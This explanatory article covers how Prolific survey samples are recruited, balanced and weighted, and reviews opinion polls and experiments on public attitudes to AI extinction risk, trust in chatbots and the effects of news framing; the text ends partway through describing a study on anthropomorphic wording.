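# Surveys of public attitudes to AI risk that recruit through Prolific

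## How Prolific samples are recruited, balanced and weighted

Prolific is an online platform where people sign up to take part in research for pay. University researchers and research nonprofits use it to ask the public whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction, whether governments should regulate it and how much they trust it. A researcher can collect a thousand responses within a few days. The respondents to some of the best-known surveys on AI risk came from Prolific.

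Survey researchers call Prolific an opt-in panel because its members volunteer. In 2026 it had 101,954 active members in the United States, 53,504 in the United Kingdom and 12,785 in Canada (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, 2026). About one American adult in 2,600 is an active member. How well such a small group can represent the public depends on who joins, who answers and how researchers adjust the answers afterwards.

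### From sign-up to approval

Most people who register go onto a waitlist first. Prolific admits them based on researchers' demand for their demographic group and expertise, not in order of sign-up, so some wait hours and others months, according to Prolific's *What is the sign-up waitlist?*. The company therefore shapes the mix of its pool before any researcher posts a study. New members then confirm an email address, a mobile number and a photo ID. The ID must match the date of birth, country and gender they gave at sign-up, and Prolific's *Verification and Onboarding Guide* also requires a PayPal account in the same name. These checks make it hard for one person to run several accounts, but they don't make the people who join typical of their country.

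Members also answer profile questions, such as their age, location and interests, and researchers use the answers to filter who can enter a study, according to Prolific's *How are studies distributed?* Eligible members get places mainly on a first-come, first-served basis, although Prolific sends fewer invitations to people who have completed many studies recently.

*Hybrid Panels* (Romberg, Gummer and colleagues, 2026) describes a German survey of June 2026 for which the team invited 6,032 Prolific members who lived in Germany and spoke fluent German. Of these, 1,260 started and 1,201 finished; 45 left early and 14 ran out of time. Recruitment stopped once the places were full, so the one-in-five ratio of finishers to invitations is not a response rate. The team opened the places in four batches, on a weekday morning, a weekday evening, a public holiday and a weekend morning, to get a more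 varied sample than a single launch would bring.

The researcher sets a fixed reward based on how long the survey should take. Prolific requires at least £6 or $8 an hour and recommends £9 or $12. Romberg and colleagues paid the German minimum wage, €13.90 an hour, for a survey that took about eleven and a half minutes. Pay also affects the sample, because the lowest rate people will accept varies with demographics and attention span. A badly paid study therefore draws on a narrower part of the pool.

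Most surveys include at least one attention check, a question with an obvious correct answer used to identify people who are not reading. Prolific's *Why do you need checks in your study?* permits two designs. A researcher can tell respondents which option to pick, or can include an absurd statement, such as "I swim across the Atlantic to get to work every day", and fail anyone who agrees. In a survey of five minutes or more, a participant has to fail two checks before the researcher may refuse payment. Prolific also warns that checks can change how people behave in the rest of a study, which matters most for experiments.

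Finally, the researcher reviews the submissions and pays only for those they approve. Prolific removes members who collect too many rejections, and automatically approves submissions that nobody reviews within 21 days. Under the rules in Prolific's *Who should I reject?*, a researcher may also exclude a respondent from the analysis for falling short on one of the study's own measures, but must still pay them. The number of people a survey recruited therefore often differs from the number it analysed.

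### Three kinds of sample

The simplest design is a convenience sample, in which anyone who passes the filters may take part until the places run out. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risk of human extinction, ran ten Prolific surveys of 50 people each, requiring only that respondents be adults living in the United States or the Netherlands. With this design, the time a survey opens can affect who takes part. When Sehgal and colleagues opened a survey to American, British and Canadian members without quotas, 1,779 of the 2,500 respondents were British, although Prolific has nearly twice as many active members in the United States. This was partly because the survey opened during the British morning.

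A researcher can instead balance the sample on one or two traits. Prolific's quota option splits places evenly between men and women unless the researcher chooses otherwise, and it accepts further traits, up to 75 combinations, according to Prolific's *How do I balance my sample within demographics?*. An even split by sex alone does not balance the sample by age, education or politics.

The third design is what Prolific sells as a representative sample, available only for the United States and the United Kingdom. The standard version uses five age bands, two sexes and five ethnic groups, making 50 subgroups. Prolific gives every subgroup one place and shares out the rest in proportion to the census. Within each subgroup, places still go to the first eligible people to take them. If some remain empty after 48 hours, the researcher can drop the age requirement for those places. Other versions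 replace ethnicity with political party or region, and an American version of up to 1,200 people uses both ethnicity and party.

Prolific's "representative" samples are only loosely representative, because the quotas cover just a handful of traits and, as Prolific points out, every respondent is a user of an online research platform. Prolific does not yet match on education or socio-economic status, though it plans to. The oldest age band is 55 and over, so a sample could meet its quota with people in their late fifties and contain hardly anyone over 75. Rounding to whole people also distorts small samples. For example, a group that makes up 0.2% of the population gets one place among 300 respondents, although its proportional share is 0.6.

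Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), for example, used quotas for sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, a survey of beliefs about whether AI systems could have such experience. They recruited 838 American adults between 8 and 30 May 2024. The survey screened out 12 who failed an attention check, under a preregistered rule, and one more left before reaching the check. That left 825 people for the analysis, of whom 752 completed every part. The team calls the sample nationally representative. In this literature, the phrase usually means that the sample matches the country on the quota traits, and it does not mean that the respondents were chosen at random.

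### Correcting a lopsided sample

Without quotas, Prolific samples tend to be more liberal and more educated than the public. In 2023 a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, replying to the Existential Risk Observatory's account of its surveys, warned against drawing conclusions from Prolific data without reweighting. The commenter described Prolific's members as quite liberal and quite educated, and said 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Biden's actual share of the two-party vote in 2020 was about 52%. The comment is weak evidence for the exact figure, and the pool may have changed since, but in 2026 Romberg and colleagues also cautioned that Prolific respondents are likely to be disproportionately young, left-leaning and highly educated.

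When a sample doesn't match the population, the usual remedy is weighting, or counting some respondents more and others less so that the sample matches the population on known traits. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. If graduates are twice as common in the sample as in the country, for example, each graduate gets a weight of one half.

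| Invented example | Share of sample | Share of population | Weight | Support for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 70% | 35% | 0.5 | 60% |
| Everyone else | 30% | 65% | 2.17 | 40% |

The raw result is 0.70 × 60% + 0.30 × 40% = 54% in favour. The corrected result is 0.35 × 60% + 0.65 × 40% = 47%, so the correction alone turns a majority into a minority.

Weighting becomes difficult when it has to correct for many traits at once. Five age bands, two sexes, five ethnic groups, four levels of education, three party affiliations and 51 states and districts would make 30,600 types of person, and a poll of two or three thousand people would have no respondents in most of them. Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) addresses this by first fitting a statistical model of how opinion varies with each trait, so that estimates for types with few or no respondents also draw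 on data from similar types. The researcher then predicts opinion for every type and averages the predictions, weighting each by that type's share of the population. With only the two groups in the table and plenty of respondents in each, MRP would also give about 47%.

Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, used multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) in a June 2023 Prolific poll on the CAIS statement, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence declaration that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. It sampled 2,503 American adults and kept the 2,407 who consented, answered the questions and passed the attention checks. The model used age, sex, race, household income, education, party, state and the state's Republican vote share in 2020, many more variables than the quotas in a Prolific representative sample. As a check, Rethink Priorities also weighted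 the answers by how often people used the internet, which barely changed the estimates, but neither method could supply the views of Americans who are almost never online.

All these corrections assume that, within each type, people who join Prolific think like people who do not. Suppose that in the invented example 60% of graduates on Prolific support the policy, but only 50% of graduates in general do. True support is then 0.35 × 50% + 0.65 × 40% = 43.5%, but the weighted survey still gives 47%. A larger sample would not help, because it would add more of the same sort of graduate. The assumption may be harder to accept for AI than for some other subjects, because people who earn money from online tasks may well know AI tools better than other people of the same age and education. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* tests for such gaps by comparing answers from Prolific with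 those from Ipsos and other panels.

### How YouGov and probability panels choose respondents

The polling firm YouGov also relies on volunteers, who earn points that they can exchange for small rewards. On Prolific, eligible members choose which studies to take, and the quickest fill the places. YouGov instead chooses which members to invite to each survey, as its *Methodology* explains, and uses what they told it when they joined to assemble a group that resembles the population. YouGov (2026) describes a technique called sample matching, which starts from a high-quality picture of the whole population, such as the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. For its regular American tracking polls, the firm draws a random sample from that survey and looks for panel members who match the people in it.

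YouGov then weights the answers. For the trackers, it uses gender, age, race, education, party identification, voter registration, and turnout and vote in the 2020 presidential election. The Prolific pool seems most skewed on education and past vote, and Prolific's standard representative sample doesn't balance on either. YouGov's weighting therefore gives some protection against these skews, which researchers using Prolific have to add themselves. It still relies on the same assumption, and YouGov concedes that weighting "cannot account for characteristics not included in weighting". YouGov also uses MRP to forecast elections, and those forecasts can be checked against the vote count, but there is no equivalent check for a survey on fear of AI.

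People can join a probability panel only if they are invited. The main example in the United States is Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, which has roughly 10,000 members. Pew sends invitations to a random sample of households from the Postal Service's list of residential addresses and asks the adult with the next birthday to respond, according to its *The American Trends Panel*. Members who do not use the internet can answer by telephone. Because Pew knows each person's chance of selection, it can build that chance into a starting weight, and it then adjusts the weights to population benchmarks to allow for people who declined or dropped out. With an opt-in panel, as Gallup points out, that chance is unknown. Some self-selection remains in a probability panel because many people ignore the invitation, but the panel starts from nearly the whole adult population rather than from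 people who went looking for paid surveys.

### Answers written with AI

A newer worry is that AI writes some respondents' answers. Prolific's *Submission guidelines* forbid AI assistance unless the researcher asks for it. Two studies from 2026 measured how often members use it anyway. Neither lists an author who works for Prolific.

Romberg and colleagues, who work at the German social science institute GESIS and at German universities, asked 1,201 respondents directly whether they used AI in their work on Prolific. Six percent said they used it to generate answers or to choose among the options, and 73% said they did not use it at all. Most of the rest said they used it to polish their wording. The researchers promised that the answer would not affect payment or reach Prolific. Even so, the true share could be higher, because respondents were being asked to admit to something the platform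 bans.

In an October 2026 study, Sehgal and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania and the Hasso Plattner Institute first asked 504 Prolific members directly whether they had ever used AI to help complete a Prolific study, and 11% said yes. Another 1,996 members saw lists of statements and reported only how many were true, which hid their individual answers. The researchers compared the average counts with and without the statement about AI and estimated that 14% had used it, which is too close to 11% to show that members asked directly had been hiding much AI use.

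To study behaviour, the same team then obtained ChatGPT histories and Prolific records from 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, matched them by time, and had an AI model judge whether ChatGPT had contributed to an answer. About 68% of these people had used it on a Prolific study at least once, but it had contributed to only 7,100 of their 712,930 submissions, or 1%. Nearly two thirds of those 7,100 came from 21 people. The estimate could be too high because weekly ChatGPT users probably use AI more than other Prolific members do, or too low because three quarters of the participants also used other chatbots, whose histories the researchers did not collect.

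If 1% of the answers to a yes-or-no question came from a chatbot, they could shift the result by at most one percentage point, far less than the seven points that an excess of graduates produced in the invented example. But opinion questions are affected too, since more than half of the assisted submissions involved attitudes, evaluations or other personal responses. The rate can also be much higher than average in individual studies. Sehgal and colleagues cite published estimates from 0% to 35%, most of them from single tasks.

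Programs that complete a whole survey without a human are a separate problem, though they appear to be rare so far. Sehgal and colleagues cite 2026 research that puts them at no more than 1% of respondents on most platforms. Defences would be weak if they became more common. Researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and broke an explicit ban on AI in the instructions. Prolific's optional detector for AI assistance covers only open-ended questions, not the rating scales and multiple-choice items that opinion polls mostly use.

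## What opinion surveys on Prolific have found

The best-known Prolific result on AI risk dates from 2 and 3 June 2023, when Rethink Priorities polled Americans on the CAIS statement within days of its release. Its figures are now out of date. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. By 2026, the figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. The June 2023 poll is still worth studying because it asked about the same danger in several ways and got answers that at first seem to conflict.

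### Agreement, probability and worry in June 2023

Rethink Priorities estimated that 59% of American adults agreed with the statement, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. It also asked whether people supported or opposed the statement, and estimated that 58% supported it, 22% opposed it and 18% were neutral. The poll varied which question came first and randomised the direction of the answer scale, so neither question order nor scale direction can explain the majority. Adults under 25 were the most likely to disagree, but most of them still supported the statement.

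Rethink Priorities also asked for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, because someone can agree that a risk deserves priority and still think it is small. The estimated mean was 26%, but the typical American's answer was lower. The median was 15%, the most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of adults would answer exactly zero.

The mean is misleading because most answers are near the bottom of the scale and a minority of very high ones raise it. Suppose ten people answer 0, 1, 1, 3, 10, 20, 30, 50, 65 and 80. Their mean is 26, their median is 15 and their most common answer is 1, much as in the poll. Six of the ten answers are below the mean, and the three highest make up three quarters of the total. Rethink Priorities therefore recommends showing the whole distribution.

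The median is higher than the 5–10% that Rethink Priorities cites as the median in a survey of AI researchers, but even this figure should be read with caution, because respondents may not have had a firm grasp of what different percentages mean. Their answers also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll, which offered a scale of verbal options, an estimated 66% of adults thought extinction from AI "not at all likely". Opinion is very unlikely to have changed that much in seven weeks, so most of the gap must come from differences in how the two polls asked the question.

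Few people were very worried about AI in their daily lives. An estimated 68% worried about its negative effects "only a little bit" at most, including 24% who did not worry at all. Worry had barely changed since April. A randomly chosen American in June had a 52% chance of being more worried than one chosen in April, where 50% would mean no difference. Agreement with the CAIS statement is therefore a poor guide to how much people worry about AI. Rethink Priorities also warned that people who agree with the statement may not support particular policies, and that people who reject it may still favour some measures against the risk.

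### Why some people disagreed

To find out why people disagreed with the statement, Rethink Priorities recruited 1,101 American adults on Prolific who had not taken its earlier AI surveys and asked them to explain their answers. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into themes. One explanation could fall under several themes.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
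|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| Humans will keep AI under control | 9% |
| AI brings benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% |

Many of these people objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war rather than to concern about AI. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Some who ruled out extinction still wanted AI monitored or feared that governments would misuse it. The 26% who disagreed in the June poll therefore probably included people who would back action on AI, and a statement without the comparison might have drawn less opposition.

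Other priorities were cited by 43% of younger respondents and 28% of older ones. Climate change came up often, which may help explain why adults under 25 were the most sceptical group in June. Rethink Priorities found the age difference in priorities while exploring the data and recommends confirming it in a larger sample. It also did not weight the answers, so the 31% who disagreed in this survey are not comparable with the June estimate.

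The belief that AI was not yet a threat is probably the most outdated, because it rested on what people saw AI do in 2023. One respondent thought danger was far off because Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could not reliably transcribe a text message. Many treated AI's limits at the time as reason enough not to worry, without considering how long preparations might take. As Rethink Priorities points out, people do not always know why they hold a view, so answering these objections might not have changed their minds.

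### How many people name AI unprompted

Both of those surveys present respondents with the idea of extinction from AI. The Existential Risk Observatory instead uses free recall, where respondents write their own answers rather than choose from a list. It asks American adults on Prolific who speak fluent English to name the three events most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Anyone who names AI, robots or computers counts as aware of the risk, but an answer of just "technology" does not count.

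The Observatory gives its sample size as 300 but publishes no margins of error. For a random sample, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n is the number of people. At 34% and 300 people, the margin is 5.4 percentage points either way. A rise between two surveys is subject to the error in both, so the margin on the latest rise, from 24% to 34%, is 1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76/300 + 0.34 × 0.66/300), or 7.2 points. The table gives margins for the whole series, calculated with the same formulas and assuming 300 people in each survey.

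| Survey | Named AI | Margin | Rise since the last survey | Margin on the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | ±2.9 | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | ±3.7 | 5 points | ±4.7 |
| April 2024 | 15% | ±4.0 | 3 points | ±5.5 |
| December 2025 | 24% | ±4.8 | 9 points | ±6.3 |
| Summer 2026 | 34% | ±5.4 | 10 points | ±7.2 |

The two latest rises are larger than chance would readily produce, although the true size of the last one could be anywhere from about 3 to 17 points. The rise in the months after ChatGPT's release barely exceeds its margin of error, and rounding in the published percentages could account for the excess. The rise from 12% to 15% could easily be noise. The rise over the whole period is 27 points, with a margin of error of about 6, so chance cannot explain it.

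Otto Barten, the Observatory's director, also suggests, more tentatively, that awareness is now growing faster than in the previous two years. By the published figures, it rose by about half a point a month between April 2024 and December 2025 and has risen by more than a point a month since then. But with 300 people per survey, sampling error alone could produce a difference of that size. Barten's personal impression is that the latest increase comes from faster progress in AI and media coverage of what he calls the "rogue AI summer", but a single open question cannot test this.

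All these margins assume random sampling, which Prolific does not provide. The Existential Risk Observatory reports no weighting or quotas, so its samples may lean towards graduates, liberals or heavy users of AI. A constant lean would distort the level more than the trend, but the mix of respondents could also have changed between surveys. The title of the Observatory's December 2025 post, *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" means existential risk), therefore claims more than the data support. In the text, however, Barten calls the method rough and says that some respondents do not take the questions seriously or contradict themselves. He was similarly cautious about the newest figure, saying, "I don't think the 34% by itself is a very meaningful number."

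Readers of the December post also pointed out that a person may know the case for extinction from AI and still consider three other dangers more likely, in which case the survey counts them as unaware. Barten replied that this should matter little, because few people have three other serious extinction worries. That is not wholly convincing, since people who rejected the CAIS statement readily named nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as more pressing. Because the list has only three places, AI could also move up if fear of another danger, such as a pandemic, had faded since 2022.

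The Observatory has also asked people directly for a probability of extinction. Barten prefers free recall, which measures whether AI comes to mind, because many respondents gave a number, sometimes a high one, without seeing any existential risk from AI. He says the two methods usually showed similar trends. Their levels can be very different, though. In April 2023, 12% of the Observatory's respondents named AI unprompted. Two months later, by Rethink Priorities' estimate, 87% of Americans would put the chance of extinction from AI above zero when asked. Rethink Priorities agrees that open answers can reveal people's spontaneous perceptions of risk, and it used the same format in its own survey in summer 2024.

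Barten reports that people who name AI, and some who do not, often support far-reaching regulation such as a government-mandated pause, but he gives no percentages in his posts on the series. In December 2025, he still thought majority support for regulation aimed specifically at extinction risk was unlikely.

### Trust in chatbots in the United Kingdom

People express less fear in surveys about the AI they already use. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 about large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It used a Prolific representative sample balanced on age, gender and region. Both researchers work at the Oxford Internet Institute. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, supported the study.

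Most respondents trusted chatbots at least somewhat to give accurate information on public matters. The share was 63% for elections, 67% for health, 69% for legal matters, 70% for climate change and 71% for public services, but only 38% for personal relationships. No more than about a quarter trusted chatbots "very much" on any topic. Each person rated only two of the six topics, so each figure is based on roughly 650 people and has a margin of error of about four points.

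People trusted experts and online search more than chatbots. They also trusted friends and family more, except on climate change. But they trusted chatbots more than social media, and more than newspapers and television on every topic. Among those who used a chatbot at least weekly, 31% used one at least occasionally for personal and emotional support, and 25% for deep conversation.

Most respondents were enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots (77%) and most were worried about the risks (70%), so at least 47% must have felt both. The median answer was 60 on a scale from 0 (more harms than benefits) to 100 (more benefits than harms). Men scored about seven points higher than women and other respondents after the researchers allowed for age, education, politics and chatbot use.

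Regular use made the biggest difference. The odds of trusting a chatbot were 3.3 to 4.5 times as high among people who used one at least weekly as among everyone else, depending on the topic. Regular users also scored 19 points higher on the scale of benefits and harms. Enock and Margetts acknowledge that their sample used chatbots more than other British surveys suggest the public does. If the 19-point gap holds in the population, the sample's average score would be about 1.9 points too high for every ten percentage points by which it over-represents regular users. Having a degree made no detectable difference to the score, so weighting by education would do little to remove this bias.

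Enock and Margetts did not ask how governments should regulate chatbots, and they leave that to future research.

### Which failures Americans notice and whom they hold responsible

In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 Americans about how they think about the failures of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images. They collected almost all the answers in August 2025. The team works at Carnegie Mellon University and received part of its funding from Meta, which develops such systems.

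Each respondent read about one of 24 situations involving a fictional chatbot called Waso. In one, the respondent was cooking for a friend with a nut allergy and asked Waso for recipes. About half the respondents read only the setup and described what could go wrong. The others also read what did go wrong and judged how likely something similar was in real life. In the allergy example, Waso suggested a recipe with a cereal containing nuts. Eight specialists in responsible AI had checked which type of failure each situation illustrated.

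People who had to think of a failure themselves mostly described chatbots giving bad answers. About 28% described poor or unsatisfactory output, and 27% hallucination, in which a chatbot makes things up. They rarely mentioned malicious use, or developers collecting and using data improperly, although both are common in publicly reported incidents. People who did not use generative AI brought up data more often, and one of them called the technology a product of theft.

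Li and colleagues conclude that people notice the failures they meet as users and are often unaware of those that begin with developers. The evidence for the second claim is weaker, because someone who doesn't mention a problem may still know about it. Most situations also put the respondent in the role of Waso's user, which the team concedes may have discouraged people from thinking of users as a source of harm. As with extinction, people accepted far more possibilities when the survey described them than they volunteered. They tended to rate misuse and careless use as more likely than other kinds of failure. Everyone who read about classmates using Waso to write their essays thought this very likely, but only one person thought it very likely that Waso would answer with gibberish.

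Before reading about Waso, respondents explained their opinion of generative AI's impact, and 43% mentioned only good effects. Job losses were the most commonly mentioned specific harm (13%), followed by environmental damage (12%) and a loss of creativity or critical thinking (10%). These figures probably understate public concern, because the recruitment notice mentioned generative AI and likely attracted people who already used it. For this reason, Li and colleagues describe the result as a convenience sample, even though they began with a Prolific representative sample.

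When the survey asked who should address the potential harms, 49% named governments or regulators and 47% named AI companies, a gap too small to rank one above the other. Respondents answered in their own words and could name several parties, and 30% wanted the work shared. Many thought companies were best placed to fix the problems because they had built the systems, but thought government would have to make them do it. Only 12% gave responsibility to users, mainly for checking what a chatbot tells them, and 7% to the general public. Some said companies should first disclose the risks, or that schools should teach people about them.

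## What experiments on Prolific have found

In a survey experiment, researchers show different material to randomly assigned groups and compare their answers to measure how much the material changes opinion. An unrepresentative sample distorts this measurement less than it distorts the results of a poll.

### Why random assignment helps

Suppose 1,000 Prolific members join a study, and a computer randomly gives half of them an article about AI risk and the other half nothing. The sample has too many graduates, liberals and heavy chatbot users, but each half has about the same number of them, so the skew cancels out when the researcher compares the two groups' averages. If the group that read the article is more worried, by a wider margin than chance would produce, the article is very probably the cause.

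The size of the effect may still be wrong for the public. If the article raises worry by 10 points among graduates and by 4 among everyone else, the average effect is 8.2 points in a sample with 70% graduates (0.70 × 10 + 0.30 × 4), but 6.1 points in a population with 35% graduates (0.35 × 10 + 0.65 × 4). The experiment would show the right direction but overstate the size by about a third. The direction can also be wrong, but only if the article has opposite effects on different people. If it instead lowered worry by 6 points among non-graduates, average worry would rise by 5.2 points in the sample but fall by 0.4 points in the population.

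### Headlines about extinction and concern about present harms

Critics of extinction warnings often argue that such warnings distract people from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim in three Prolific experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data.

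Study 1, in February 2024, recruited 3,000 Americans. Study 2, in May, recruited 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Study 3, in June, recruited 4,800 Americans. The samples were balanced on gender and ideology, which addresses Prolific's liberal lean but not its excess of graduates. Nobody could take part twice.

In each study, three groups read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI's existential risks, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that what the groups read would differ in content but not in tone.

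Respondents then rated possible outcomes of AI. In Study 1, they rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each one, which the researchers call capability. The researchers later suspected that this question mixed up how probable an outcome was with how serious it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately about its likelihood over the next ten years and its impact if it occurred. In Study 3, they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

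Headlines about existential risk made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings rose by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3, roughly equivalent to one reader in four moving up a step. Immediate harms remained the larger worry. Respondents in Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing them and that they were more likely to occur, but rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about equally. Random assignment does not correct this ranking for the skews of the Prolific pool, because the ranking describes the level of opinion and not the effect of the headlines. The ranking also dates from June 2024, and the share of Americans naming AI as an extinction risk in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys has more than doubled since that spring.

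If existential headlines distract people, ratings of immediate harms should fall. Hoes and Gilardi report seven estimates of this effect:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
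| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases. Only the perceived impact of immediate harms in Study 2 fell, by 0.42 points, the largest change in the table.

### How far the results rule out distraction

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. But Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and about three of them would pass that threshold by luck even if the headlines changed nothing. They therefore adjusted the p-values upwards to allow for the number of tests. The fall in Study 2 had a p-value below 0.005 before the adjustment and 0.051 after it, so it narrowly missed the usual threshold but is still some evidence of an effect.

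Study 3 gives a better reason to doubt the distraction effect. Its estimate was a rise of 0.11 with an unadjusted p-value of 0.45, which implies a standard error of about 0.146 and a 95% interval from −0.18 to +0.40. A fall of 0.42 is well outside that interval, but a fall of 0.1 is within it, so Study 3 provides good evidence against a large distraction effect and little against a very small one.

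The two studies also differed in ways that might explain the conflict. Half the respondents in Study 2 were British, and each person rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind. The respondents in Study 3 were American and rated every statement. Someone who has just read about human extinction might also rate the impact of biased hiring software lower by comparison, while caring about it just as much.

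Finding no consistent evidence of an effect is weaker than showing that there is none. To show that, researchers have to set a threshold below which an effect would be too small to matter, and then show that the whole plausible range falls within it. The paper's title makes the stronger claim, that existential narratives "do not distract", while its results section reports no "consistent evidence" that they do. Hoes was also more cautious in a statement from the University of Zurich, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

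One reply, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, accepts the finding and objects only to Hoes's description of extinction risk on social media as "sci-fi doom". It argues that people who worry about one danger from AI usually worry more about others. The rise of 0.18 in Study 1 fits that view, although it shrank in Study 3. But rating scales make it easy to be worried about everything, because a high score for one risk doesn't limit the scores for others, whereas attention and money are limited.

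The distraction argument is about more than what individuals think. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) explains that critics also accuse technology companies of using talk of extinction to look responsible while escaping pressure over present harms, and politicians of using it to cover their own failures. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, counts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether extinction warnings affect funding, political agendas or regulators' attention, a question that showing headlines to Prolific members cannot settle.

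### Before-and-after tests of articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory used a simpler design for its first tests of media coverage. In December 2022 it gave participants in its ten American and Dutch surveys an article or video about extinction from AI and asked the same questions before and after. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. On the free-recall question, 40% of participants added AI to their list or moved it up. Videos raised probability estimates by 4.8 points more than articles did.

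A second round in April 2023 tested seven items on 350 Americans. The Existential Risk Observatory recorded increased awareness in 52% of those given a piece from *The Economist* and in about 30% of those given either of two Fox News items. The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade more people, since over 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist* but only about 58% did in Fox News. With 50 people per item, though, the margin of error on that 22-point gap is about 19 points, and the items differed in length, argument and speaker. A *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of shutting down advanced AI development, raised participants' average estimate of the probability of extinction by 11 points. Another *Time* article, which Barten co-wrote, raised it by about 4.

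Participants in the same round also answered questions about a pause of at least six months in training systems more advanced than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. According to the Existential Risk Observatory, support for a voluntary pause by AI laboratories rose from 24% to 39%, and support for a government ban if the laboratories failed to pause rose from 22% to 35%. Support for a voluntary pause was highest, at 54%, after videos from CNN and CNBC. Both videos had titles that called for a pause, so participants heard the case for the policy immediately before being asked about it.

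When a reader commented on the small samples, the Observatory replied that they were large enough to detect large changes. That is a fair answer about random error, but a bigger sample would not fix the design. People who answer the same question before and after a video about AI wiping out humanity can easily guess what the researcher hopes to find. Some will raise their answer to please the researcher, and others because leaving it unchanged seems to suggest that they were not paying attention. Without a control group that answers twice but watches something else, nobody can tell how much of the rise from 13.5% to 20.3% came from the video's argument.

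Another problem with the 40% figure is that the Observatory counted everyone who moved AI up the list but treated everyone who moved it down as showing no effect. Even if participants had shuffled their answers at random, this method would still have shown increased awareness. The average probability avoids this problem because rises and falls offset each other.

In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson asked readers directly whether a short text had changed their concern. The pilot study had 80 participants from Prolific and 20 friends and family members, and 79% reported more concern. The answer options included three degrees of increase and only one of decrease. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, concludes that influencing public concern is highly tractable, but the answers may reflect politeness as much as persuasion.

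A randomised control group removes much of this difficulty. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, by Johanna, describes a master's project at the University of Oxford that assigned 1,200 Americans to a fearful article, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two or no article. Johanna does not name the recruitment platform, so this may not be a Prolific study. The fearful article raised perceived risk most, and 9% of its readers chose the highest level of risk, against 2% of the control group. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, with no clear difference between them. Readers therefore seem to respond to such material even when they have not answered the same question beforehand. However, Barten pointed out that the project used only one article for each emotion, so something other than tone could explain why one did better than another.

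AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* also tests arguments for AI risk, but its participants came through Positly rather than Prolific.

### Stories, wording and themes

Researchers can keep the before-and-after questions and still make a fair comparison if they randomly vary what people read in between. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment of this kind, led by Tabi Ward. In it, 1,794 Prolific members in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia each read one short story about a danger such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots or AI-designed chemical weapons. Some versions focused on a single victim and others gave statistics about many. Concern rose after every story, but pressure to give the expected answer could have inflated the increase. That pressure was much the same for both versions, so the difference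 between them is more trustworthy. Stories with a single victim left readers only 0.06 points more concerned than stories with statistics.

The researchers attribute the difference to vividness, because readers found the single-victim stories more vivid and people who found a story vivid were more concerned. This explanation is less certain than the comparison, because the experiment randomised the victims but not how vivid readers found the stories. People who are already worried about AI may find any story about it more vivid.

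Anthropomorphic wording, which describes AI as if it were human, appears to matter even less. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans on Prolific between January and May 2026. Four groups read neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems, with or without phrases about how such systems "think". A fifth read a "Doomsday packet" of three articles on catastrophic risks. The analysis covered 815 people, 97 of them in the Doomsday group.

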